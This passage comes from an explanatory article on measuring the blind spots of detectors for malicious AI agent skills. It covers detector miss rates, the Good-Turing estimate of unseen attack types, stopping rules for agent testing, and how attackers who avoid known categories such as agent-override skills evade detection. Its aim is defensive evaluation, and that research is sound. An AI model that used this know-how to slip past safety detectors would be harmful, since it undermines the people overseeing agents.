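A detector can also make the opposite mistake and classify unfamiliar skills as safe. In the main tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 7.0% of malicious skills. On SkillSafetyBench, a collection they had not used before, it missed about 109 of 154 (71%) and wrongly flagged about 2 of 112 harmless skills. With GPT-5.4, it missed 34%. Some of these misses may reflect different definitions, since SkillSafetyBench covers unsafe behaviour in general.

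Detectors can therefore miss unfamiliar harmful material or flag unfamiliar harmless material, and a withheld-family test has to report both error rates. However the data is split, the test cannot cover undiscovered families, because researchers can only withhold families that somebody has already discovered. Undiscovered families may be harder to detect for the same reasons that nobody has discovered them.

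### Estimating how much is still unseen

The Good-Turing estimate addresses a different question, namely how likely the next case is to be of a type that nobody has recorded. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have yet to see. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies it to facts in a model's training data, defines it as the fraction of samples that occur exactly once:

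chance that the next case is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of observations

This works because the type of a randomly chosen observation is missing from the other observations only if that type occurred once. The share of observations whose type occurred only once therefore indicates how often a new observation would be of a type not yet seen.

For example, MalSkills sorted its 400 confirmed malicious skills into six types. Data theft accounted for 359, attempts to override or deceive the agent for 26, and remote code execution for 12. Each of the other three types appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next malicious skill would be of a new type is 3/400, or 0.75%.

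The estimate depends on how finely researchers divide the types. If every malicious skill with different text counted as its own type, the estimate could approach 100%. If researchers have to fit each case into a fixed list, the estimate can be misleadingly low. Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 vulnerabilities using a list of 13 techniques. Even the rarest technique appeared four times, so the estimate is zero. That isn't evidence that no other techniques exist, because the list had no category for them.

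Defending against a type may also require seeing it more than once. In *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh extend the estimate to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times.

Li and colleagues apply the idea to deciding when to stop testing an AI agent. A developer who recalculates the estimate after every session, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound that should hold throughout testing with 95% probability, no matter when the developer stops.

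The bound was tested on about 5,000 real coding sessions, in which a language model had identified failures that were then grouped into 538 types. It held throughout in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated tests, each drawing up to 3,000 sessions. But the true chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure began at about 15%, and it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%.

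The experiment also has some verification bias. The language model examined only the 1,033 sessions with low scores for overall success, and the researchers counted the rest as free of failures. An agent that completed its task but leaked a password could therefore have counted as a success. Li and colleagues chose this set-up to test their mathematics, so the bias matters more for the figure of 538 types than for the method.

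The mathematics assumes that each session is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for a coding agent's ordinary mistakes. Under this assumption, every discovery makes the next surprise less likely, because one more type is known. Li and colleagues write that if the probability could change arbitrarily between draws, the problem would be "hopeless", because past draws would contain no information about future ones.

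An attacker who avoids known types can change the probability in this way. Suppose 5% of attackers read the list of six types and choose one that isn't on it. Then at least 5% of new attacks are of an unrecorded type, nearly seven times the estimate of 0.75%. Collecting more of the old attacks would make the estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to 5%. Publishing a longer list might make matters worse by showing attackers what else to avoid.

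The estimate would be corrected only if defenders caught some of the new attacks. If their detector recognises only the six known types, none of the new attacks enters the sample, and the estimate stays at 0.75% or falls, however common the new attacks become.
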